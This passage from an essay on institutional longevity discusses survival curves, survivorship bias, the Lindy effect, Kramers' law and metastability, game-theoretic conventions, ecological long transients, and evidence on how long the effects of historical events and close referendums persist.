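| American church congregation | 69 years | 37% |
| Empire | 210 years | 72% |

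The first row shows a danger of extrapolating. The curve implies that one emperor in a thousand would reign for 100 years, but no emperor has, and none could have before modern medicine. The curve describes the risk of losing power over a few decades, when old age is only one of several dangers. At longer horizons, old age becomes the main danger and the curve no longer applies.

### Survivorship bias

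Universities seem to last unusually long. Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, wrote that about 85 institutions in the Western world had existed in recognisable form since 1520, and 70 of them were universities. The others included the Catholic Church and the parliaments of Iceland and the Isle of Man.

Kerr's figure leaves out universities that closed, so it can't show how likely a university was to survive. The list of survivors would be the same whether Europe had 75 universities in 1520 or 300. Drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted is called survivorship bias. Estimating a hazard rate requires a list of all the institutions that existed at some starting date, including those that later failed.

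Europe had 143 universities in 1789 and only 83 in 1815, according to Walter Rüegg's *A History of the University in Europe*. This 42% fall over 26 years corresponds to a hazard rate of at least 2% per year, several times that of Ciliberti's empires. The French Revolution and the Napoleonic Wars closed universities in several countries during the same period. Over a century of peace, the same universities might have looked almost indestructible. Because one upheaval can close dozens of universities at once, these 143 provide far less evidence than 143 independent cases would.

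The same bias affects stories about very old companies. The Japanese temple builder Kongō Gumi traditionally dates its founding to 578, and it stayed independent until 2006. At the half-life Daepp and colleagues found for listed companies, the chance of lasting even a thousand years is about 1 in 10^30. Kongō Gumi doesn't disprove their result, because it was a family business in a trade with steady demand, unlike a typical listed company. But it would be a mistake to conclude from listed companies that no company could last a thousand years, or from Kongō Gumi that family businesses usually last for centuries.

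Leaving out surviving states also biases estimates of the average lifetime downward. Suppose many states formed in 1800, each with a constant hazard rate of 1/300 per year. By 2026 just over half of them would have ended, after an average of 99 years, which is about a third of the true mean of 300 years. Survival analysis avoids this bias by including the surviving states and treating each one's present age as a minimum for its lifetime.

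This matters most for recent cases. An empire founded in 1500 can appear in a list of fallen empires only if it lasted less than about 525 years. Scheffer and colleagues stopped their data at 1800, partly because many later states still exist. The magazine Resource gives a second reason, that states now behave in fundamentally different ways. Scheffer told the magazine that modern technology and economic cooperation may have a stabilising effect, and that nobody knows whether the old pattern still holds.

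### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the tendency for things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. If it holds for institutions, an institution's age is evidence of how much longer it will last. The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where people in show business gossiped about which performers would last. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting societal collapse, credits the mathematician Mandelbrot with the formal version and the writer Nassim Taleb with extending it to human projects in general. Taleb exempts things that perish naturally, such as people.

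*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long the detectable signals of alien technology might last, states the strict form of the law. Something that has reached age L has an expected remaining life of

E[remaining life] = aL

where a is a positive constant. For any lifetime distribution, the hazard rate equals one plus the slope of the expected remaining life, divided by the expected remaining life itself. Here the slope is a, so

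hazard rate = (1 + a)/(aL)

The hazard rate is then inversely proportional to age, and the survival curve is a power law, falling in proportion to L^(−(1 + a)/a).

With a = 1, a hundred-year-old institution lasts another hundred years on average, and a thousand-year-old one another thousand. A small number of extremely long-lived institutions raise this mean, so most fall well short of it. Only a quarter of the institutions that reach any given age survive to twice that age, and the median remaining life is only 41% of the current age.

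The earlier example of fragile and sturdy regimes showed that the average hazard rate can fall even when no regime becomes safer, because the fragile ones end first. A falling rate therefore does not establish that institutions grow stronger as they age, though some may, perhaps because they build up loyalty, wealth or experience. *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) traces this result to the statistician Frank Proschan's 1963 work on air-conditioning failures in a fleet of Boeing jets. The equipment seemed to become more reliable with time when the records were pooled, but the failures on each aircraft fitted a constant rate, which differed from one aircraft to another.

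Toby Ord generalized the point in *The Lindy Effect* (2023). He showed that the effect can arise when every individual hazard rate is constant but uncertain, and even when every rate is rising. For example, suppose the same half-fragile, half-sturdy group of regimes has starting hazard rates of 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000 per year, and each regime's rate rises by a tenth of its starting value every century. After 200 years, each surviving regime's hazard rate is 20% higher than at the start, but the average hazard rate among survivors has fallen from about 1 in 95 to 1 in 650 per year because nearly all the fragile regimes have gone.

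So we can have good reason to trust an old institution more than a new one without having reason to think that age strengthens it. Its age is evidence of how durable it has been all along. A country that copies a very old constitution can't assume the copy will last as long, because the text may not be why the original survived. The country that wrote it may have been rich, well defended or lucky.

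Sorting of this kind always pushes the average hazard rate down as a group ages. If the average for empires nevertheless stays constant, as Arbesman and Ciliberti found, then either all empires had nearly the same hazard rate, or many became more vulnerable with age and this hid the effect of sorting. Kemp's averages of 155 years for the largest empires and 326 for states in general make it hard to believe that all the rates were the same. The "memoryless" result is therefore compatible with individual empires ageing.

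The same reasoning applies to the results of Scheffer and colleagues. If the early rise in risk is real, it must have been steeper for many individual states than for the group. The levelling off after 200 years could appear because the most vulnerable states have already ended, even if the survivors are still ageing. It is therefore weak evidence that the risk to a 300-year-old state has stopped rising.

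Another version of the argument uses no data about similar things. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned that if we observe something at a random moment in its life, we are unlikely to be seeing it very close to its beginning or end. There is a 95% chance that we are seeing it in the middle 95% of its life, in which case its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. Gott applied this to humanity, which is about 200,000 years old, and got a range from 5,100 to 7.8 million more years. The range is wide because the argument uses only an age. An estimate should also use whatever is known about the causes of survival and extinction.

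### Two curves with the same median

The shape of the survival curve makes little difference at short horizons and an enormous one at long horizons. Suppose two historians agree that the median lifetime of an institution is 210 years. One uses an exponential curve. The other uses

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/210)

On the second curve, the hazard rate is 1/(210 + t), so it falls with age. An institution of age t has an even chance of lasting another 210 + t years.

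The second curve can arise even if no institution becomes safer as it ages. Suppose each institution has a constant hazard rate r, and the rates are exponentially distributed across institutions with a mean of 1/210 per year. Averaging the survival probability exp(−rt) over those rates gives exactly 1/(1 + t/210). Gott's argument gives the same formula for the remaining life of something that is now 210 years old. The two historians may therefore disagree only about whether all institutions share one hazard rate, as the first thinks, or have widely varying rates, as the second thinks.

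| Time horizon | Exponential curve | S(t) = 1/(1 + t/210) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 72% | 68% |
| 210 years | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 years | 4% | 17% |
| 10,000 years | about 5 in 10^15 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 years | about 1 in 10^1433 | about 1 in 4,800 |

At 100 years the two historians nearly agree, though the exponential curve gives a slightly higher chance of survival. The gap between their curves is roughly the size of the random error in the share surviving to 100 years, which is about 3.5 percentage points with 168 empires. At 10,000 years, the first historian considers survival practically impossible, while the second expects one institution in fifty to survive.

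Thousand-year records can help choose between these particular curves. Of 168 empires, the exponential predicts that about 6 would last a millennium, and the second curve predicts 29. Ciliberti's list has about five. The list includes only fallen empires, and recent empires haven't had time to last a thousand years, but these limitations seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. The second curve is therefore probably far too optimistic about empires at a thousand years.

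The exponential is still unreliable at 10,000 years. Suppose that 99% of empires follow it and the other 1% are sturdier, with a hazard rate of 1 in 100,000 per year. The chance that a randomly chosen empire lasts 1,000 years rises only from 3.7% to 4.6%, or from about six empires out of 168 to about eight, which is too small a difference to detect in a sample of this size. But the chance of lasting 10,000 years rises from 5 in 10^15 to nearly 1%, and almost all the survivors come from the sturdier group.

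Collecting more history would help only a little, because the oldest states are about 5,000 years old and no state could yet have lasted 10,000 years, however stable it was. Taagepera found that the typical duration of large polities hadn't changed in five millennia, which gives some support to projecting the same rates forward by a few centuries. Projecting them over a million years assumes that the rates stay constant for 200 times as long as states have existed, and that no rare type of institution is missing from the data. Whether the rates would still hold after AGI arrives is a separate question.

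Historical lifetimes include no example of an institution that lasted 10,000 years, but they can't rule one out. Even if a historian could show that none of the 168 empires was of the sturdy type, the rule of three would still allow up to 1.8% of all empires to be sturdy, which is enough to give a randomly chosen empire more than a 1 in 100 chance of lasting 10,000 years. Claims about periods this long therefore have to rest on the causes of failure and on whether something could remove them.

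## Metastability: stable on one timescale, unstable on a longer one

A metastable state is one that a system keeps for a long but finite time before a random disturbance suddenly moves it to another. In a simple model from physics, the metastable states are two valleys with a hill between them. A ball sits in one valley while the ground shakes at random. Most shakes push the ball a little way up the slope, and it rolls back. Very occasionally, several shakes in the same direction carry it over the hill, and it settles in the other valley.

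Someone who watches for much less than the typical escape time will see a ball that always returns to the same place, while someone who watches for much longer will see it move back and forth between the valleys. Without any shaking, the ball would stay in its valley forever, as *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) explains, so we can't tell how long it will stay from the shape of the landscape alone.

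### Kramers' law

The average time that the ball takes to escape follows Kramers' law:

mean escape time ≈ C × exp(barrier height / noise strength)

The barrier height is the climb from the bottom of the valley to the lowest pass out of it. The noise strength is how hard the shaking is, which in a chemical reaction corresponds to temperature. C is a time that depends on how sharply the valley floor and the pass curve. The law is accurate when the noise is weak compared with the barrier. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, writes that the exponential part came from 19th-century chemistry, but mathematicians did not fully prove the version with C until 2004.

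The exponential comes from repeated attempts. In any short period the ball has a small chance p of getting over the hill, and p shrinks exponentially as the hill gets higher relative to the noise. After a failed attempt the ball rolls back to the bottom and starts again, so it needs 1/p attempts on average. Because failed attempts don't affect later ones, Berglund notes, the escape time becomes memoryless as the noise gets weaker. This suggests that empires could have a constant hazard rate if they recovered fully from each crisis before the next one came.

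The escape time is extremely sensitive to the ratio of barrier to noise. The last column of the table uses a value of one day for C.

| Barrier ÷ noise | Escape time ÷ C | Mean escape time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 150 | 5 months |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 60 years |
| 15 | about 3.3 million | 9,000 years |
| 20 | about 490 million | 1.3 million years |

Doubling the barrier, or halving the noise, can extend a state's expected lifetime from 60 years to 1.3 million. An analyst who estimates the ratio of barrier to noise at 15, give or take 5, therefore can't tell which of these lifetimes to expect. In this model, raising the ratio by only about 10 would cut an empire's hazard rate 32,000-fold, which is what a million-year institution would need. A similar decrease would make a million-year institution as short-lived as an ordinary empire.

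Kramers' law also assumes that random shocks can be arbitrarily large. In *Chaotic Kramers' Law*, Deser, Römer and colleagues (2025) studied shocks of limited size, using a simplified model of the Atlantic currents whose collapse would substantially cool Europe. Such a system is almost certain to switch states eventually if shocks have no size limit, but it may never switch if they do. So the claim that a metastable state must eventually end depends on what kinds of shock are possible.

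### Two states with unequal lifetimes

Suppose a system leaves state A at a rate of 1/1,000 per year and state B at a rate of 1/100,000 per year. B is the deeper valley. Call the two rates a and b. In the very long run, the system spends a share a/(a + b) of its time in B, which is about 99%. The chance that it is in B after t years is

starting in A: 0.99 × (1 − exp(−(a + b)t))

starting in B: 0.99 + 0.01 × exp(−(a + b)t)

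The gap between the two is exp(−(a + b)t).

| Time horizon | In B, having started in A | In B, having started in B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 99.99% | 99 |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 99.9% | 90 |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 99.4% | 36 |
| 10,000 years | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.004 |

Over 10 years, the system's state depends almost entirely on where it started. After 10,000 years, it is in B about 99% of the time, whichever state it started in.

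The gap has a characteristic time of 1/(a + b), or 990 years, by the same formula as for the parliamentary reform and the mangrove islands. That is close to the average lifetime of A, the less durable state. B lasts 100,000 years on average, but a system that starts in A will probably reach B within a few thousand years without intervention. Moving the system from A to B today therefore adds only about 990 years to its expected total time in B.

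Weaker noise makes the long-run prediction more certain, but the predicted outcome takes longer to arrive. Suppose C is one year for both states. Halving the noise then squares both lifetimes, to a million years for A and 10 billion years for B. The long-run share of time in B rises from 99% to 99.99%, but a system that starts in A now takes about a million years to leave.

### The short run and the ultralong run

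Economists faced the same problem in predicting which conventions a society will adopt. *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 1998) describes a population whose members repeatedly meet in pairs and choose Up or Down. Each gets 2 if both choose Up, 1 if both choose Down and nothing if they differ. If everyone chooses Down, nobody gains by switching alone, so the worse convention persists. People abandon it only if more than a third of the population switches at once, because Up then becomes the better choice for everyone else.

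Now suppose that people occasionally experiment with the other choice at random. Sooner or later, enough of them will experiment in the same round to tip the population from Down to Up. Tipping it back requires more than two thirds of the population to experiment at once, which is far less likely. The population therefore behaves like the two-state chain and spends nearly all its time at Up in the very long run. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the concept of stochastic stability for such cases in 1990. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time spent in it doesn't shrink to zero as experiments become ever rarer. Papers from 1993 by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and by Young, developed this concept into a way to predict conventions without knowing a society's history.

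The convention that prevails in these models need not be the better one. In another of Sandholm's games, two people each get 5 if both choose Up and 2 if both choose Down. If they choose differently, the one who chose Up gets nothing and the one who chose Down gets 4. Down is the safer choice for someone who has no idea what the other will do, and the population spends nearly all its time in that convention.

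How much history matters depends on the time horizon. Binmore and Samuelson (1994) distinguish four horizons in *Muddling Through*. They had developed the distinction in earlier work, partly with Richard Vaughan.

- In the short run, the population has little chance to move from where it began.
- In the medium run, it starts to shift towards choices that pay better.
- In the long run, it may settle on a convention, and its starting point determines which one.
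- In the ultralong run, random shocks move it from one convention to another so many times that its starting point no longer matters.

Binmore and Samuelson point out that Kandori, Mailath and Rob used "long-run" for what Binmore and Samuelson call "ultralong-run". So two economists can disagree about whether history decides a model's outcome in the long run, and both can be right because they mean different timescales.

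The mathematical result also depends on whether population or time goes to infinity first. In *Musical Chairs*, Binmore, Samuelson and Vaughan (1995) found that a model without random shocks approximates a large enough population well over finite periods. If the population goes to infinity before time does, the experiments average out and the outcome depends on history. History stops mattering if time goes to infinity first, because even the most improbable burst of experiments eventually happens. Real societies have finite populations and finite time, so we need to know how long such a burst would take to occur.

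Glenn Ellison argued in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) that describing behaviour over a finite horizon requires knowing how fast the process converges, and that in large populations where anyone may meet anyone, history largely determines what people do. Sandholm gives an example using the first game. If 200 people start at Down and each experiments 10% of the time, the chance of a switch to Up in any round is about 1.5 in 10^19. At one round per second, the average wait for a switch is about 200 billion years, or about 15 times the age of the universe. With 20 people, the same formula gives about 420 rounds, or seven minutes.

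Sandholm concludes that we should expect a population to keep the convention it started with, rather than switch to the stochastically stable one, unless the population is small and fixed in size. He also cites his work with Ady Pauzner on growing populations, in which they found that if experiments are rare enough, even very slow growth makes it virtually certain that the population will never switch.

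The wait can be much shorter if people deal only with their neighbours. Suppose the players stand in a circle and each meets only the two people on either side. If two adjacent people switch from Down to Up, their neighbours do better by copying them, and Up spreads around the circle by two people per round. Population size then has little effect on how long the first switch takes. Binmore and Samuelson report Ellison's comparison for 100 people, in a game where a person prefers the favoured choice once 33 others have adopted it. Halving the rate of experiments roughly doubles the wait when people meet only neighbours, but multiplies it by more than eight billion when they meet everyone.

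The wait also depends on how people make mistakes. In the standard model, people always choose the best response except when they experiment, but Binmore and Samuelson assumed that people "muddle", sometimes dropping a good choice or keeping a bad one. In an example with 100 people, this cut the average wait from about 1.7 × 10^72 to about 300,000. Change is also faster when it can happen in small steps with stable stopping points between them, according to *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability* (2000). Similarly, under Kramers' law, crossing one barrier with a ratio of 10 takes about 22,000 attempts, but crossing two barriers with ratios of 5, with an equally deep valley between them, takes only a few hundred.

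An estimate of how long a bad convention will last can therefore be wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude because of details that are hard to observe, such as who meets whom and how often people make mistakes.

### Looking stable without being in a valley

Ecologists have found that a system can also look stable when no barrier holds it in place. In *Transient phenomena in ecology*, Hastings, Abbott and colleagues call a pattern a long transient if it looks settled for a long time and then gives way to another pattern in a much shorter time. This shift needs no change in outside conditions, and the formal definition in *Long transients in ecology*, by Morozov, Abbott and colleagues (2020), requires conditions such as birth and death rates to stay constant.

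One cause is a ghost attractor, the remnant of a stable state that no longer exists. If the landscape changes until a valley flattens into a very gentle slope, the ball rolls so slowly that it seems to be at rest. Hastings and colleagues give the example of an invader that will eventually drive out a native species but may appear to coexist with it for a long time if conditions are close to those in which the two could coexist. A ball that rolls along a ridge towards a pass also slows down there before it falls off to one side, which ecologists call a crawl-by. According to Morozov and colleagues, the length of a crawl-by is inversely proportional to the rate at which small deviations grow.

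Long transients also occur in slow-fast systems, in which one part changes much faster than another. The spruce budworm, an insect that eats fir needles, reproduces far faster than fir trees grow. Its numbers can stay low for decades while the foliage slowly changes, and then rise sharply. Someone who tracked only the insects would see no reason for the outbreak.

Some transients last for many generations. Hastings and colleagues list laboratory beetles whose numbers stayed almost constant for about 15 generations, or 70 weeks, before swinging widely. European voles have kept to one pattern for some 60 generations, or 30 years, before switching to another. In some simulations, a regular pattern holds for hundreds of generations and then breaks down. So even a community that passes Connell and Sousa's test of one complete turnover may not be stable. The simulations show that abrupt shifts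 can happen without any outside cause, but in the field an unnoticed cause is much harder to rule out.

A ghost also has a different hazard rate from a valley. With weak noise, a ball in a valley is no closer to escaping after a thousand quiet years than at the start. A ball on a gentle slope, as in a ghost, gets closer to the edge every day, so its hazard rate starts near zero and then climbs steeply. Ageing in states may take this form. Two institutions with the same quiet record could therefore have very different prospects.

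### Clear lakes beside the Rhine

In *Long Transients Near the Ghost of a Stable State*, Van Geest, Coops and colleagues followed 70 lakes on the floodplains of the lower Rhine in the Netherlands from 1999 to 2004. Such lakes tend to be either clear and full of underwater plants or turbid with few. Each condition reinforces itself, because plants help keep the water clear and clear water lets light reach the plants.

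Every summer the researchers estimated how much of each lake the plants covered, and counted a lake as plant-rich if they covered at least 20% of it. The share of plant-rich lakes fell from 63% in 1999 to 28% in 2003, then jumped to 54% in 2004. Dry spells explain the high figures. When the Rhine runs very low, many of the lakes partly or wholly dry out, which kills fish and may help plants germinate once the water returns. In 1998, 21% of the lakes dried out over at least half their area. In 2003, when the river reached its lowest level since records began in 1824, 39% did. In the years between, fewer than 5% did.

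The decline is harder to explain because no drought or comparable event occurred between 1999 and 2002. Many lakes still lost their plants, some within a year and others only after several. Nutrient levels did not differ significantly between lakes that stayed plant-rich, stayed plant-poor or shifted. Van Geest and colleagues propose that a dry spell pushes a lake into the clear state even when its water is too rich in nutrients for that state to be stable. In their model, a lake stays clear for a long time if it is only slightly past the point where the clear state loses stability, but turns turbid quickly if it is far past that point. Other studies suggest that smaller lakes are closer to having a stable clear state, and the smaller lakes did stay clear for longer.

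The evidence is consistent with a ghost but doesn't prove there is one. The comparison by size covers only 12 small lakes and 16 larger ones, and the researchers didn't fit their general model to individual lakes. The lakes may instead have stayed clear until fish that make water turbid, such as bream, came back. Van Geest and colleagues reply that the river floods almost all the lakes every winter, so fish had plenty of chances to return, though they concede that bream may avoid lakes full of plants. Ecologists also disagree about whether shallow lakes have two stable states, and the apparent split between clear and turbid lakes can disappear when researchers average their data over several years. Even so, someone who surveyed one of the slower lakes for three summers could reasonably have called it stable shortly before it turned turbid.

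Francis, Abbott and colleagues argue in *Management implications of long transients in ecological systems* that it is often difficult or impossible to tell a transient from a lasting state by observation. The difference affects what people should do. At Cedar Creek in Minnesota, researchers added nitrogen to grassland for several years, and two European species displaced a diverse mix of native grasses. The European species remained dominant for decades after the researchers stopped, even though soil nitrogen had fallen back to its original level. Francis and colleagues consider two explanations. The new state may be stable, in which case the native grasses will not recover without help, or it may be a long transient called a crawl-by, in which case they will recover by themselves, but perhaps only after decades. In similar experiments in England, where people mowed the plots twice a year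 and removed the cuttings, the native mix recovered quickly. Mowing could help in either case, but waiting makes sense only if the state is a transient. People who hope that a bad regime will collapse without outside pressure face the same uncertainty.

### Whether societies resemble landscapes

Nobody has measured a society's barriers or its noise. A chemist can separate the two by heating a reaction and measuring how much faster it goes. Historians usually have only lifetimes, and they can't calculate the ratio of barrier to noise from these without also knowing C, which roughly reflects how often a society has a chance to change. Suppose an empire lasts 300 years on average. The ratio is about 5.7 if it faces one potential crisis a year, and about 11.6 if it faces one a day. Both fit the record equally well, but if some technology halved the noise, the mean lifetime would rise to 90,000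 years in the first case and 33 million in the second. We therefore can't use Kramers' law to forecast from the record of past empires how long a society would last in a calmer world.

Kramers' law may also describe the wrong kind of shock. In it, the ball escapes when many small shocks happen to add up, which is why a higher barrier helps so much. Societies also face rare but enormous shocks. In Clauset's model of war, a regime that became able to survive wars ten times as deadly would last only about three times as long before a war destroyed it. But if shocks have an upper limit, as in the work of Deser and colleagues, a strong enough regime might never fall. Over very long horizons, survival depends mostly on the largest possible shocks, about which we have the least evidence.

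The landscape also changes. The two-state chain reaches its 99% figure only if both rates stay constant for thousands of years, but weapons, economies and forms of government can change completely within a century or two. If the landscape changes faster than a society crosses barriers, the long-run shares never apply. A regime might then fall because its valley has disappeared rather than because of a shock. If the valley gradually becomes shallower, the hazard rate rises with age, as Scheffer and colleagues found for young states.

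Perhaps the biggest difference is that people act on purpose. Unlike a ball jostled at random, people who plan a coup wait for a moment when the government is weak. They also coordinate. In Sandholm's example, 200 people who experiment independently would take 200 billion years to change their convention, but 67 of them could do it in a single round by agreeing in advance. Governments know this, so they raise the barrier by arresting organisers, censoring messages and making constitutions hard to amend. AI could help either side. Forethought's argument that machines need not age, die or rebel is, in these terms, a claim that AGI could greatly reduce the noise inside an institution, though we can't tell from the physics whether it would.

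These objections rule out using the models to calculate how long a society will last, but some logical points still follow from them. A state can recover from every shock for as long as anyone watches and still be certain to end on a longer horizon, so past recoveries don't refute a prediction of eventual collapse. A collapse also need not have a large or recent cause, so historians who look for one behind every collapse may sometimes be looking for something that never existed. And a state can be the most likely outcome in the very long run without being likely on any horizon that people care about. Someone who expects a better form of government to win eventually, simply because it serves people better, still has to say how long a worse one could last first. In Sandholm's example, the wait for a convention that would give everyone twice as much is 200 billion years.

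## How long the effects of past events and laws have lasted

We can't infer how long a coup or a vote makes a difference from how long states and laws last, as the parliamentary reform showed. That requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Researchers usually look for similar places where the event didn't happen and measure how long they differ from the places where it did.

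Comparing places that had different regimes can easily mislead about how long a regime's effects last. *Persistence*, Hans-Joachim Voth's 2020 survey of this research, describes a study by Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln of Germans who had lived under communism. They were much more likely than West Germans to favour redistribution, and the gap was closing slowly enough to take one or two generations to disappear. Some of the gap might have existed without communist rule, because eastern Germany was already different before 1945. Fewer people there went to church, more women worked, and more people voted Communist.

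A correlation between past and present conditions does not show that one caused the other. Voth reports that countries' average incomes in 1500 account for 20% of the variation in their incomes in 1998. Perhaps early wealth helped countries to grow, or perhaps the same advantages, such as access to the sea, made them rich in both periods. If the second explanation is right, a windfall in 1500 would have made no difference by 1998.

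### Cities that recovered from bombing

Wartime bombing makes a good test because it devastates some places and spares others in the same country. Donald Davis and David Weinstein compared 114 Japanese cities that suffered very different amounts of damage in the Second World War. Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland compared 584 districts of Vietnam, using each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the wartime border between North and South, to help separate the effect of the bombs from that of earlier differences between districts.

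The philosopher David Thorstad reports in *The scope of longtermism* on two studies of wartime bombing. Half a century later, the most and least affected areas did not differ to a statistically significant degree in standard measures such as population, poverty and consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

A city that regained its pre-war population had not necessarily recovered fully. Japan's population grew by more than a fifth between 1940 and 1955, so a city that had only returned to its old size was probably still smaller than it would have been without the bomb. The comparison with less damaged cities is a better test, but it can't detect effects that the whole country shared. If a government taxes undamaged cities to rebuild the others, the gap closes partly because the undamaged cities lose money. Thorstad also points out that the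 atomic bombings helped to end a major war, which affected far more than the bombed cities.

Other temporary shocks did leave lasting local differences. Voth's examples include the division of Germany after 1945 and the American towns that grew where traders once had to carry their boats overland. He also describes a study of Roman towns by Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch. Urban life in Britain collapsed after the legions left, and the towns that emerged in the Middle Ages were much more likely to have good access to rivers or the coast. French towns survived on their Roman sites, and many remained in worse locations for centuries.

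One explanation is that a shock fades when there is only one stable arrangement to return to. A bombed city, for example, may still have the good harbour that drew people there. If there are several stable arrangements, a temporary shock can have a lasting effect by pushing a place from one to another.

### Slave trades and pogroms

Some of the best-known claims about lasting effects concern the African slave trades. Nathan Nunn argued in 2008 that the countries from which traders took the most slaves are poorer today as a result. In 2011, Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that people from heavily raided ethnic groups trust others less, including their own relatives and neighbours. Such lasting distrust is plausible because most of the captors were African, so suspicion could protect a family, and parents had good reason to teach it to their children.

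But poverty also lowers trust, so the slave trade might have kept trust low by making a region poor. Voth therefore gives great weight to Nunn and Wantchekon's test of people who had moved away. Those from heavily raided areas still trusted less. Their present surroundings can't fully explain that, though the places where they grew up still might.

In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth looked for continuity over a much longer period. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns accused their Jewish neighbors of poisoning the wells and murdered them. Voigtländer and Voth compared 325 towns that had Jewish communities both then and between the world wars. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely in towns with a plague-era pogrom as in towns without one, and the Nazi share of the vote in 1928 was 1.5 times as high. The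 towns with pogroms also deported a larger share of their Jewish residents and sent more letters to *Der Stürmer*, a fiercely antisemitic newspaper.

The sixfold difference is less impressive in absolute terms. Only about 20 of the towns had attacks in the 1920s. The paper's averages imply that about 8% of the towns with medieval pogroms were attacked in the 1920s, compared with a little over 1% of the other towns (probably one or two of them). The correlation between medieval and modern attacks is 0.17, so a town's medieval history explains about 3% of the variation in modern attacks.

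Hatred of Jews persisted less in trading cities, such as members of the Hanseatic League, and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. Voigtländer and Voth think the hatred persisted partly because so few people moved. Most of the towns were small, and some commemorated their attacks on Jews. Deggendorf in Bavaria celebrated its 1337 attack every year until 1968.

Voigtländer and Voth use the pogroms of 1348–50 as a sign of how antisemitic a town already was, so their result doesn't show that the pogroms caused the violence of the 1920s. Würzburg, one of their examples, had also seen massacres of Jews in 1147 and 1298. If some accident had prevented its plague-era pogrom, the town might have been just as hostile six centuries later. The result is therefore much better evidence of how long an attitude lasted than of how long a single event mattered.

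An effect can also seem to disappear and then return. Voth cites research by Christian Ochsner and Felix Roesel on Austrian towns that the Ottomans attacked during their sieges of Vienna in 1529 and 1683. For most of the 20th century, these towns voted no further to the right than others. After the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning in 2005 against Turkish membership of the European Union, its support rose more in these towns than elsewhere. Someone who measured the effect in 1990 would have concluded that it had disappeared long before.

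### Neighbours that resemble each other

The most serious criticism of this research is statistical. Neighbouring towns tend to be alike, so 300 towns may contain only as much information as a few dozen independent ones. Ordinary tests that ignore this overstate how sure we can be. The economist Morgan Kelly made this argument in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). His *Understanding Persistence* (2020) reported that the effects in 25 leading studies typically shrank by more than half after basic checks for geographical trends.

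A simulation in Conley and Kelly (2024), a later paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, shows how large the problem can be. They placed 250 imaginary towns on a map and gave each one a "historical" value and a "modern" value. The two values were unrelated, but each varied smoothly across the map, so nearby towns had similar values. An ordinary test should find a significant link between two unrelated variables about 5% of the time, but here it found one 38% of the time. In 8% of the simulations, the t-statistic, which measures how far a result stands out from chance, was above 4. Results that strong should almost never occur by accident, but they are common in this literature.

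Voth, whose pogrom study Kelly had tested, replied that Kelly had made the results look fragile by choosing each paper's first and simplest analysis. In the simplest analysis from a paper linking Protestantism to education in 19th-century Prussia, random noise with a realistic geographical pattern outperformed the real data in 56% of simulations. After Voth added the paper's full set of controls, noise did better in only 1%. For the pogrom study, Kelly had used only one of five outcomes, the 1928 Nazi vote. For another, attacks on synagogues in 1938, noise did better in 2% of simulations.

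To address the first objection, Conley and Kelly used the versions with full controls from 30 studies. They then added a flexible adjustment for geographical patterns and a stricter margin of error. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level. The table gives their p-values, which are the chances of seeing a link at least as strong if none existed.

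| Study | Original method | Simple trends added | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade and income | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.24 |
| Slave trade and trust | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Medieval pogroms and later antisemitism | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Protestantism and education | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.12 |

The effects may be real despite the results in the last column. The correction usually divides the map into just four large regions and treats them as roughly independent. With so few regions, a t-statistic has to exceed 3.2 rather than about 2 to count as significant, so the test will often miss a real effect. In the Prussian study, the geographical adjustment reduced the estimated effect by only about 17%, and most of the lost confidence came from the wider margin of error. The trust study's result, by contrast, was already far from significant after the geographical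 adjustment and some extra controls, before Conley and Kelly widened the margin of error. Their verdict on history's legacies is that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

Voth had argued that standard corrections were good enough. In *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, Müller and Watson (2024) found that these corrections can fail when neighbours resemble each other very strongly. Voth has since helped write software that tests for this problem and corrects it, described in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026). Researchers no longer seem to dispute that false results are a danger, though they may still disagree about how large the danger is in any particular study. There is evidence that events matter for centuries, but it is much weaker than the original papers suggested.

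### Laws that barely passed

Referendums allow a cleaner comparison. A proposal that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5%, but only the first becomes law. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff used this similarity to study more than 800 policies that American states had put to a vote since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, treats the result of a very close vote as nearly random.

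Zach Freitas-Groff's main result, according to Stanford IRISS's profile of his work, is that a policy that narrowly passed was 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later than one that narrowly failed. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed.

Immediately after the votes, all of the winning proposals are in force and none of the losing ones are, a gap of 100 percentage points. Over a century, the gap shrank by about 20 points because winning proposals were repealed and by about 40 because losing ones were adopted. So the votes came to matter less mainly because defeated proposals later passed. Someone who looked only at how long laws survive would have missed two thirds of this decline.

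Most of the narrowing happened in the first few decades. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect at about 50 years. At a constant rate, the gap would fall to 25 points after a century, but he found about 40. His explanation is that people pay attention to an issue around the time of a vote and then move on, which leaves the law as it is. He found less persistence for policies that were likely to attract more interest later. Sorting may also contribute, as it does with fragile and sturdy regimes. Some defeated proposals have determined supporters who try again until they win, and the proposals left after that are the ones nobody is pushing.

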